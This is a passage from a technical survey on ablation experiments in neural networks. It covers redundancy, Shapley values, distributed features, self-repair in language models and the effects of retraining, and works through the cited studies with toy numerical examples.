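Mueller also describes how a unit can affect other parts of a network without changing the network's answer. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a unit might push a network towards a wrong answer while also activating a later unit that cancels that push. Removing the earlier unit removes both effects, so the score doesn't change.

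Keeping only the units whose removal changes the output can therefore miss parts of a mechanism. Earlier researchers had traced how a small language model, Pythia-70M, continues numbered lists. Their map included a component that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring the effect of each removal on that component instead of on the model's answer. This search found the missing inputs, which were detectors for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. But the approach also turns up many incidental units, such as one for numbered citations.

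### A class that suffers less

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between classes. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained a digit classifier with three layers of 64 filters and two layers of 512 neurons. They removed a random half of the units in one layer, repeated this 100 times and averaged the change in accuracy for each digit. Accuracy fell most for 7s and least for 3s. Meyes and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the network uses much more of its capacity for 7s, but acknowledged that it might instead store 3s more redundantly.

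These explanations can imply opposite things about how many filters a digit uses. Suppose an experimenter removes 32 of 64 filters at random, and a digit becomes unrecognisable if the filters it depends on are removed.

| How the network stores the digit | Chance of losing it |
|---|---|
| One filter | 50% |
| Three filters, all needed | 88% |
| Three filters, any one suffices | 12% |

A small average drop in accuracy on a digit could mean that few filters are involved, since a digit stored in one filter survives more often than a digit that needs three. It could also mean that more filters are involved, since a digit with copies in three filters survives more often still. Removing filters one at a time would distinguish these two cases, because removing the single filter would cause a large drop, while removing any one of the three copies would not. If the damaged network tends to output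 "3" when uncertain, the drop for threes will also be small, however they are stored.

Meyes and colleagues checked whether the classes with the highest original error also lost the most accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.26 in the digit network, 0.60 in a network trained on Japanese characters and 0.48 in one trained on pictures of clothes. With ten classes in each network, none of these correlations is significant.

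### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each unit a single score that takes every combination of units into account. Imagine starting with all the units removed and putting them back one by one in random order. Each unit gets credit for the change in the score when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a network with *n* units and a score *V*, the formula for unit *i* is

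φ(*i*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other units, |*S*| is the number of units in the set, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size.

Two units can be restored in only two orders, and a unit's Shapley value is the average number of accuracy points it adds across them. If either unit suffices, the first one restored raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, adding 40 points, and the second adds none. Each unit comes first in one order, so each has a Shapley value of 20. If both units are needed, the first adds none and the second adds 40 points, so the average is again 20. If the units are independent, each adds 20 points in either order.

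Each unit's Shapley value is 20 points, whatever the accuracy with only one unit. If that accuracy is *x* for both A and B, each value is half of (*x* − 50) plus half of (90 − *x*), and *x* cancels out. The Shapley value therefore divides the 40 points fairly but doesn't show how the units are arranged. The experimenter needs the interaction term for that.

A unit can have a Shapley value of zero and still be used. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, mention a pair of neurons that helps when both are present or both absent, and does harm when only one is present. If accuracy is 90% with both or neither and 50% with just one, adding the first neuron lowers accuracy by 40 points and adding the second raises it by 40. Each neuron is equally likely to be added first or second, so its average effect, which is its Shapley value, is 0. Yet removing either neuron from the intact network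 lowers accuracy by 40 points.

Computing exact Shapley values means testing every subset of units, and the number of subsets doubles with each unit added. Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, while a layer of 512 filters has about 10¹⁵⁴. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. The number of subsets of those filters has more than 5,000 digits, and testing just the pairs would take about 148 million joint removals.

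They used sampling instead. They removed filters from the intact network in a random order, recorded the drop in accuracy at each step, and averaged each filter's drops over many orders to get its value. A filter with one backup gets credit in the orders where the backup has already been removed, so this method finds filters that single removals miss. To save time, they stopped following an order once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the remaining drops as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters, and the values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling.

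Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from Inception-v3 by holding each one at its mean output. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Any redundancy in the network does not make up for the loss of these few filters. Some of the damage may be general disruption, though, because more of the top 100 filters were in early layers, where a change affects everything that follows.

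Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for four individual classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values hurt performance on the class more than removing the filters that caused the largest drops when removed alone. We would expect this if some important filters have backups. But noise could also explain the result, because Shapley values average many measurements, while removing one of the network's 17,216 filters usually causes a tiny drop that noise can easily hide.

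Training can change how redundant a network is. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second network, which classifies faces as male or female, with and without 50% dropout on its filters. With dropout, more filters had Shapley values near zero, and the network could lose almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked, before its accuracy fell. Removing its 30 highest-ranked filters still destroyed its performance.

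### Duplicates in wide networks

Researchers can also look for redundancy by comparing units' outputs, without removing any units. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) both removed units and compared their outputs. They call units prunable if removing them hardly changes the network's answers, and redundant if their outputs are weighted sums of the outputs of other units in the layer. The two properties often occur together, but neither implies the other.

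Suppose a narrow network has a unit with output *u*, which the next layer multiplies by 1. A wider network can compute the same thing with two units in several ways.

| Outputs | Weights | Total | Result of removing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* and *u* | 1 and 0 | *u* | *u* or 0 |
| *u* and an unrelated *v* | 1 and 0 | *u* | *u* or 0 |
| *u* and *u* | 50 and −49 | *u* | 50*u* or −49*u* |

In the top two rows, the unit with weight 0 can be pruned, but it duplicates the other unit only in the top row. In the bottom row, the units are exact duplicates, yet removing either one causes a large drop in performance. No information is lost, since the remaining unit still supplies *u*, but the next layer's weights are set so that the two large contributions cancel. A large drop therefore doesn't prove that a unit carries unique information.

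Casper and colleagues measured prunability and redundancy in image classifiers of different widths, from a quarter to four times the normal number of units per layer. For prunability, they removed random units until 20% of the answers changed. For redundancy, they counted the independent patterns of output needed to account for 95% of the variation in a layer, and treated units beyond that number as redundant. In nearly all their experiments, doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. The number of units that were not surplus also grew, but more slowly.

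The balance between prunable and redundant units depended on how the random starting weights were chosen. In otherwise identical versions of AlexNet, one method produced wide networks that withstood random removals much better than narrow ones, although their units were only slightly more correlated. Another produced wide networks with much more correlated units but a far smaller gain in robustness. Robustness to removal was therefore a poor guide to how many duplicate units these networks had.

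The prunability figures do not apply directly to the removal of whole filters. Casper and colleagues treated each position in a feature map as a separate unit, so a filter still had an output at many of its positions after units were removed at random. This probably does less damage than removing the same share of whole filters, because neighbouring positions often carry similar information.

### A feature on the diagonal

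In the cases so far, each unit has either carried a piece of information or not. In distributed coding, a pattern across several units represents a feature, and each unit takes part in several patterns. With two units, the pattern can be a diagonal direction in the plane whose axes are the two units' activations.

Let *f* be 1 if a photograph shows fur and −1 if it does not, and let *n* be a signal for brightness, positive in bright photographs and negative in dark ones. All four combinations are equally common. The two units output

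*a* = *f* + *n*  and  *b* = *f* − *n*

The next layer detects fur from the sum *a* + *b*, which equals 2*f*, and brightness from the difference *a* − *b*, which equals 2*n*. On a graph with *a* and *b* as its axes, fur lies along one diagonal and brightness along the other, so neither unit represents fur alone. Both units' outputs average zero, so replacing a unit's output with zero has the same effect as replacing it with its mean.

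To remove a direction, the experimenter subtracts from the outputs the part that lies along it. If *h* is the list of outputs and *d* is an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction, the new outputs are

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

Suppose *n* is 0.5, so that a bright photograph with fur gives (1.5, 0.5). The part along the fur diagonal is (1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5). The sum is now 0, so the network can no longer detect fur. The difference is still 1, so brightness is intact. Removing whole units cannot erase fur while preserving brightness, because both units carry both features.

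How much a single unit seems to matter for fur depends on the size of the brightness signal. Suppose *n* is always 0.5 or −0.5 in one network and always 2 or −2 in another. The table gives the accuracy on fur.

| Removed | *n* = ±0.5 | *n* = ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Either unit | 100% | 50% |
| Both units | 50% | 50% |
| Fur direction | 50% | 50% |

With the weak brightness signal, *f* + *n* always has the same sign as *f*, so one unit is enough. With the strong signal, the sign of a single unit depends only on brightness, and the network needs both units to cancel the brightness out. The two columns therefore match the either-suffices and both-needed cases, even though both networks store fur on the same diagonal and read it with the same weights. Removing that direction has the same effect in both networks. It measures reliance on the feature, while removing a unit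 measures reliance on the mixture of features the unit carries.

A language model provides a real example of the left-hand column. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model and replaced some of the usual neurons with units that each combine two values between 0 and 1 into "A and B" (A × B) or "A but not B" (A × (1 − B)). One pair in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing its contribution changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, which is a change of less than about 0.1% in the probability the model typically gives to the correct next word.

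When Oskin removed the direction for function and content words from the first layer's output, the damage was 148 times that of removing a random direction of equal length. The damage was 1.6 times as large at function words as elsewhere. Removing a direction for sentence boundaries did 228 times the damage of removing a random one. He argues that many units carry each feature, so removing one unit barely affects it. He concludes that experimenters who remove only units will systematically underestimate what matters.

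The conclusion fits the toy example, but a ratio of 148 does not show how large the damage was. If removing a random direction did 0.00001 nats of damage, removing the feature's direction would do about 0.0015. A random direction is also a lenient comparison. The layer's output has 768 numbers, so a random direction accounts for about 1/768 of its squared length on average, while a direction that separates two very common kinds of word may account for far more. Some of the difference could therefore come from the size of the disturbance, the problem Kousar and Zia's shuffled control was meant to solve.

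Oskin found a similar gap between removing units from one layer at a time and removing them from all layers at once. Removing the logical units from all 12 layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from the 12 single-layer removals summed to about 3.5. This positive interaction would be expected if the layers compensated for one another. But removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary neurons from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint damage was not specific to the logical units. A positive interaction can also arise because a network tolerates one small disturbance but fails under twelve.

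### When the joint effect is smaller than the sum

A study of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells, found the reverse pattern and also called it redundancy. The removed units were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, in this case 32 at a time from a set of 4,608. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes the removal procedure. The experimenter sets one feature to zero, calculates how this changes the autoencoder's reconstruction, and adds only that change to the model's real output, which keeps reconstruction errors out of the experiment.

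Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed features singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured how strongly features in a later layer changed. He summarised the results for three features as a ratio:

ratio = effect of removing A, B and C together / sum of the three separate effects

A companion study of 20 feature pairs found a median ratio of 0.74 between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects. The ratio averaged 0.59 over seven triples related to the same biological process, and was 0.56 for an eighth triple that mixed two processes. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 measured effects on later features. Kendiukhov concluded that the features are massively redundant and that the model contains no logical gates that need several features at once.

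Two-unit cases suggest the opposite. Suppose removing both units causes a drop of 40. If either unit suffices, removing just one causes no drop, so the ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the single drops is infinite. If the units are independent, the ratio is 1. If both are needed, removing either one causes the full drop, so the ratio is 40/80 = 0.5. For three units that are all needed, it is 1/3. Ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 lie between the values for independent units and units that are all needed. Low ratios cannot rule out a gate that needs several features at once, because such a gate would produce them.

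The features' positions suggest a simple explanation. Each triple had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. If the layer 0 feature helps produce the layer 5 feature, which in turn helps produce the layer 11 feature, removing one would cause most of the effect and removing the others would add little. Consistent with this, Kendiukhov found that removing a third feature usually added almost nothing once two were gone. A limit on the measurement could produce the same result, because if one removal has already reduced a later feature's activation to zero, further removals cannot lower it.

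Features in a chain overlap in that their separate effects are largely the same effect measured several times. But they are not spare copies, and losing any one of them harms the network. The experiment measured changes in internal features, not in the accuracy of the model's predictions, so it does not show how much the model's performance relies on any of them.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

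An experimenter can test every subset of a small enough group of units. Yavuz did this with groups of 12 neurons in language models, running all 4,096 combinations for each question. In the capital-city experiment described earlier, the effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects, and no pair showed a notable interaction.

In the two-step questions, Yavuz also tried to change the answer to a specific wrong one. For the question about *The Lion King*, he replaced the values of 12 neurons with the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. The model's preferred answer changed from Scar to Simba. The same method changed the answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never changed the answer.

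Changing an answer rarely required the full group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Smallest subset, range over questions | Questions with two separate subsets |
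|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Each of these separate subsets can overturn the right answer while all the other neurons keep their normal values. This makes them different from backups, which preserve the right answer when something else fails. In this respect they resemble the both-needed case, where damage to either unit is enough to cause an error.

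Separate subsets that can each change the answer can also arise without any interaction between neurons. Suppose replacing the value of any one of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, and the effects add up. If the original margin is 3.5, any four neurons will change the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets that can do it. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and two sets of seven would have to overlap because there are only 12 neurons. Yavuz's results are consistent with this: separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the results suggest this explanation but do not test it.

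The example also shows a limit of the interaction term, which depends on the scale used to measure performance. With a margin of 1.5, replacing one neuron leaves the answer right and replacing two makes it wrong. The pair therefore has a strong positive interaction when measured by accuracy, as if each neuron were the other's backup, even though the interaction in the margin is 0. Accuracy creates interactions of its own because an answer is either right or wrong. Reporting the margin as well as the accuracy would show whether this has happened.

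In the two-step questions, the neurons' effects on the margin were nearly additive. A subset's effect averaged about 80% of the sum of its neurons' single effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed clearly from additivity. This does not mean backups are rare in language models. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons partly by their measured single effects and partly by estimates of those effects. A neuron with a perfect backup would score close to zero on both, so the search would have excluded the neurons that interact most.

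### What removing a direction leaves open

Removing a direction can remove a feature spread over many units, but only if the feature lies along a single direction. Overdetermination can happen with directions too. If a network stores fur on the diagonal of units *a* and *b* and again on the diagonal of units *c* and *d*, and either copy is enough, then removing one direction has no effect. The experimenter must again test pairs, and choosing which pairs to test is much harder because a layer has a fixed number of units but an unlimited number of directions.

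If an experimenter takes the direction from the next layer's weights, removing it will cause a large drop in accuracy almost by construction. In the toy network, the next layer detects fur from *a* + *b*, so removing that diagonal is bound to reduce its accuracy to chance. The drop confirms that the network uses this direction to produce its answer, but not that the direction represents fur. If every furry animal in the test photographs also has visible ears, removing a direction that represents ears would cause the same drop.

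Estimating the direction from examples has a similar weakness. Comparing the average outputs for photographs with and without fur gives a direction that also reflects any other differences between the two groups, such as grass behind the animals. Removing that direction may harm the network's performance because the network relies on grass. To separate the two, the experimenter needs photographs of fur without grass and grass without fur.

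The choice of replacement value matters for directions as it does for units. The formula above sets the component along the direction to zero. Removing a direction this way could do more damage than removing random ones even if the direction, like the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment, supplies only a constant level that later layers depend on. Setting the component to its mean, or to its value on a similar image, would reveal this.

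Even if the experimenter has removed every copy of a feature from a layer, a small drop in performance does not prove that the feature was unimportant to the network. Later layers may recompute the feature from other information or offset its loss through self-repair. The drop then measures only the damage remaining after the rest of the network has responded.

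## How the remaining units respond to a removal

When a network still performs well after a removal, a spare copy of the unit may have been working all along, or a later unit may have changed its output because of the removal, which is called self-repair. Measuring accuracy alone does not show which happened. A spare copy's output is the same before and after the removal, while in self-repair a later unit's output changes during the same pass through the network, without any training, and offsets part of the loss.

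### Direct and total effects

Suppose a network adds up its units' contributions to a score for the right answer, and answers correctly if the score is above 0. Unit U contributes 3. One later unit can behave in any of three ways, and the remaining units together contribute 1.

| Later unit | Its contribution, intact | Its contribution, U removed | Score, intact | Score, U removed | Drop in score |
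|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copy | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Opposing unit | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The answer stays right in every row. U's direct effect is what it writes to the score itself, with every other unit held at its intact value. Its total effect is the change in the score when U is removed and later units are free to change. The direct effect is 3 in all three rows, but the total effect is 3 in the first and 1 in the others. In the bottom row, removing U takes away 3, but the opposing unit relaxes by 2, so the score drops by only 1. Self-repair is the difference:

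self-repair = direct effect − drop in score

This gives 0 for the spare copy and 2 for both the backup and the opposing unit. To tell the last two apart, the experimenter has to check the later unit's contribution in the intact network, which is 0 for the backup and −2 for the opposing unit.

Direct effects are easy to measure in transformer language models. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the model converts the final sum into a score for every possible next word, so an experimenter can calculate how much each layer added to a particular word's score.

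### Two measures that disagree

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of removing each layer of a language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with values from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were poorly correlated outside the late layers. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because a removal should also disrupt later layers.

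When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. For example, removing layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late layers of neurons that had been lowering the score of the model's preferred word also lowered it less after the removal. In the table, the later attention layer is the backup and the late layers of neurons are the opposing unit.

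The remaining units' responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer with a direct effect of 3 would lower the score by only 0.9. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. Nearly all of that response came from opposing layers having a weaker effect.

This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, the cause earlier researchers had suspected. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would reward robustness.

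In removal experiments such as those of Morcos and colleagues, the more important components may be the better protected ones. A component's direct effect on the final score is not a complete measure of its importance either. Removing early layers did a lot of damage, although they contributed almost nothing directly to the score, because later layers used their output.

### Why a model would oppose itself

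An opposing unit can be useful in the intact model. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words the model is about to repeat. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this behaviour, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions in ordinary text.

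Copy suppression leads to self-repair because a suppressing head has nothing to suppress once the units that predict the copy are removed. In the Mary-and-John test, three heads copy the name that is the right answer, and two suppressing heads lower its score, but not by enough to change the answer. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three copying heads, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

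Backup heads also contributed, but in a different way, so even this narrow task involves at least two kinds of response to a removal. In the intact model, the copying heads' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name. Without that output, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

### Partial, noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. They removed single attention heads from several model families by replacing their outputs with values from unrelated text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens (words or pieces of words) where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the drop after removal was smaller than the head's direct effect, but the repair was usually incomplete.

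The amount of repair also varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the drop caused by removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

One source of repair they found was layer normalisation, a rescaling step that involves no change in any later unit's output. Before a model calculates its scores, it divides the running sum by a measure of the sum's own size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger. If the size is *S* before the removal and *S*′ after it, and the replacement value adds nothing to the score, then

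change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score − (*S*/*S*′) × direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% rescaling has made up nearly two fifths of the 0.5 loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they capped the share for each token between 0% and 100%, so cases where rescaling made things worse count as zero. The replacement value matters here too. For one head in a small model, the sum shrank on 91% of tokens with values from other text, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. They suggest avoiding zero, or holding the sum's size at its intact value during the removal.

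This last rescaling affects accuracy less than one might expect from the 30%. It multiplies the scores of all the possible answers by the same factor, so it cannot change which answer comes first unless the scores also include fixed offsets. It can make a network more confident after a removal without correcting any of its mistakes. Rescaling earlier in the network can change the answer, because later layers can respond differently to larger inputs.

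Rushing and Nanda also traced repair to small sets of opposing neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that helped most made up for 10% of the direct effect lost by removing one head, on over 40% of the tokens they examined. The neurons that helped most differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some helping and some hurting, and their effects largely cancelled out, so the top neurons' shares can make the repair look simpler than it was.

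### Removal as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that later units are already sensitive to the removed unit in the intact model, and that the removal only reveals this sensitivity. To test this, they changed units by varying amounts instead of simply removing them.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact claimed. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that mattered most for the verdict. Swapping the core's values between the two statements of a pair removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. They then described any value *v* put into a core neuron as a dose:

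λ = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′)

Here *a* is the neuron's output on the statement, *a*′ is its output on the partner statement, and *m* is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its output on the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0 on both statements. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which overshoots the partner's value, and +2 on the false one, which doubles the original signal. Zeroing the neuron therefore weakens the evidence for one answer and strengthens it for the other. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing a neuron's output with zero, the mean or a resampled value gives doses that vary between inputs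 and that the experimenter doesn't choose. This variation could make an orderly response look noisy.

Their law says that a later unit's contribution changes in a straight line with the dose:

contribution = own + γλ

A later unit's contribution is how far the margin fell when the unit's value was replaced with its value on the partner statement while the core was kept at the chosen dose. The "own" part of the contribution does not depend on the core. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which supports the right answer more as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, the unit is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

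Ahmad and colleagues tested neurons and other directions whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model.

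This is good evidence against a unit that does nothing until the core's signal falls below some level and then switches on. It is weaker evidence for an exact straight line. The new doses lay between the old ones, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might also fit. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so they claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1. They also studied a single task, read the answer at a single token, and chose directions with recognisable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other directions.

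The weights alone partly predicted the strength of a response. The more closely a direction's input weights matched what the core writes, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match did not predict whether the slope was positive or negative.

Only some counterweights oppose anything before a removal. If removing U sets the dose to 0, both later units that repaired the loss in the first table fit the law. The opposing unit has own = 0 and γ = −2, so its contribution rises from −2 to 0. The backup has own = 2 and γ = −2, so its contribution rises from 0 to 2, and it opposes nothing in the intact network. In Llama, several of the directions that responded also had no clear effect before the core was changed. Such units have only a sensitivity to the dose beforehand. Any self-repair must involve this sensitivity, because the weights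 do not change during a removal. The new finding is that the response is gradual and close to linear.

Rushing and Nanda would have little reason to reject that finding, because many of the neurons they found had lowered the right word's score before the removal and lowered it less afterwards. The disagreement is over whether one rule covers every case. The lines describe averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model, so they do not show that differences in dose explain the variation Rushing and Nanda saw between individual tokens.

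The two papers also give very different figures for normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that it could explain at most 4.5% of the response in the directions they checked, against an earlier estimate of around 30%. But they swapped values between matched statements, which doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum as removing a head does. Their figure also concerns the change in one later direction's contribution, whereas the 30% concerns the model's final score, so the two figures could both be right.

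### What carries over to image networks

Nobody appears to have measured self-repair directly in a purely convolutional network or in a capsule network. It is possible in principle, since removing a filter that has a negative weight into a later filter can raise the later filter's output. It is not known whether such changes tend to offset the damage or add to it.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of image network. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer trained to match images with text. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% when they held all the neurons in layer 9 at their means, but 29.6% when they replaced only what those neurons contribute to the output through later attention heads. Removing the neurons' whole effect therefore did less harm than removing part of it. They attribute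 the difference to self-repair, in which later units compensate for the removal. This is plausible, but the comparison does not show which later units are responsible, and removing only one of the neurons' routes to the output creates a mismatch with the remaining routes that could itself lower accuracy.

Kousar and Zia removed blocks from MambaVision singly, in pairs and in groups. They report compensation between blocks, which depends on what the blocks compute and not just on the size of the disturbance. Joint removals alone cannot distinguish a spare copy from a later block that changes its output in response to the removal, because both give a positive interaction.

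Normalisation is less likely to enlarge the remaining activations in most convolutional networks, because batch normalisation with its recorded mean and variance divides by the same number before and after a removal. Layer normalisation, which is common in vision transformers, recalculates its divisor for every input and can enlarge whatever remains. An experimenter should check that batch normalisation is in its test setting, because in its training setting it recalculates the mean and variance from the current images and would also rescale the remaining activations.

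Many convolutional networks also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output:

output = input + *f*(input)

A residual block adds the result of a computation, *f*, to its input, so removing *f* lets the input pass through unchanged. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this on a 110-layer network with 54 such blocks, after training it on CIFAR-10. Removing a single block made no noticeable difference, except that removing one that shrinks the feature maps did modest damage. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

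Veit and colleagues explain the effect of removing blocks from a residual network by counting paths. Information can go through each block or around it, so a network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and removing one block closes half of them. Removing ten blocks from their 54-block network left about one path in a thousand, yet the error was only around 20%. Removing 20 did severe damage. Most of the closed paths were long, and they found that training had relied mainly on short paths.

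On this account, the remaining paths were already available before the removal, so later blocks don't have to compensate for it. But the number of remaining paths should not be taken as a measure of how much information survives. Each block applies nonlinear steps to the sum it receives, so the network's output is not simply the sum of separate paths.

A simpler explanation may be that most blocks change their inputs very little. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) reports this for blocks after the first in each stage of a network. Removing a block that changes its input by only 1% will probably do little harm, whether or not the network has spare routes. Neither explanation involves self-repair, so a small drop in performance after removing a block is not evidence for it.

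In a network with skip connections, the effect of removing a filter also depends on where its map is set to zero. If an experimenter does this inside the last layer of a block, the skip connection still supplies what earlier blocks added to that channel. Setting the channel to zero after the addition removes those contributions too. Because the second removal is larger, experimenters should state which one they made when they report the drop in performance.

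Researchers would need a different procedure to measure self-repair in a convolutional network from the one used for language models. In a network without skip connections, such as VGG-16, an early filter has no direct route to the output, so its direct effect is zero by definition. An experimenter could instead remove the filter twice, once with later filters free to change and once with a chosen group of them held at the values they had for each image before the removal. If the drop is larger when the group is held, the group's changes were offsetting some of the damage. In the first table, holding the opposing unit at −2 would increase the drop from 1 to 3.

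Holding every filter in a later layer of VGG-16 at its intact value would be useless, because all the information passes through that layer and the network would produce its intact output again. The group being held therefore has to be only part of a layer, preferably chosen on one set of images and tested on another. Freezing the couplings, as in the three-capsule example, is the equivalent test for a capsule network.

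## Removing a unit and then retraining

Self-repair happens while a network's weights stay fixed. An experimenter can also train the damaged network further, which lets its weights change, or train a new network that never had the part. Researchers report all these results as a change in accuracy, but each experiment tests something different.

| Procedure | Weights that change | Question |
|---|---|---|
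| Remove and test | None | Does this network use the unit? |
| Remove and fine-tune | The remaining ones, from their trained values | Can the rest of the network take over? |
| Train from scratch without it | All, from random values | Does this design need the part for the task? |
| Train under a penalty | All, from random values | Does the task need this property at all? |

Fine-tuning continues training from the trained weights, usually with smaller corrections and fewer passes through the training images than the original training. A penalty is a term added to the error that training reduces. It grows with some property, such as class selectivity, so training pushes the network to do the task with less of that property.

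### One filter, four procedures

Suppose a network sorts photographs into zebras and horses, with equally many of each. Let *s* be 1 if the photograph shows stripes and 0 if it does not, and let *g* be a signal for grass, which is equally common behind both animals. A layer has three filters, with outputs

A = *s*,  B = *s* + *g*,  C = *g*

The next layer gives B and C a weight of 0 and answers "zebra" if A − 0.5 is above 0, which makes every answer right.

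| Procedure | What the next layer calculates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | A − 0.5 | 100% |
| Remove A and test | −0.5 | 50% |
| Remove A and fine-tune | B − C − 0.5 | 100% |
| Train from scratch with two filters | (new filter for *s*) − 0.5 | 100% |
| Train under a penalty on selectivity | (new filter for *s* + 5) − 5.5 | 100% |

Without A, the network classifies every animal as a horse. Fine-tuning can then recover *s* exactly by raising the weight of B to 1 and lowering the weight of C to −1, which eliminates the 50-point drop.

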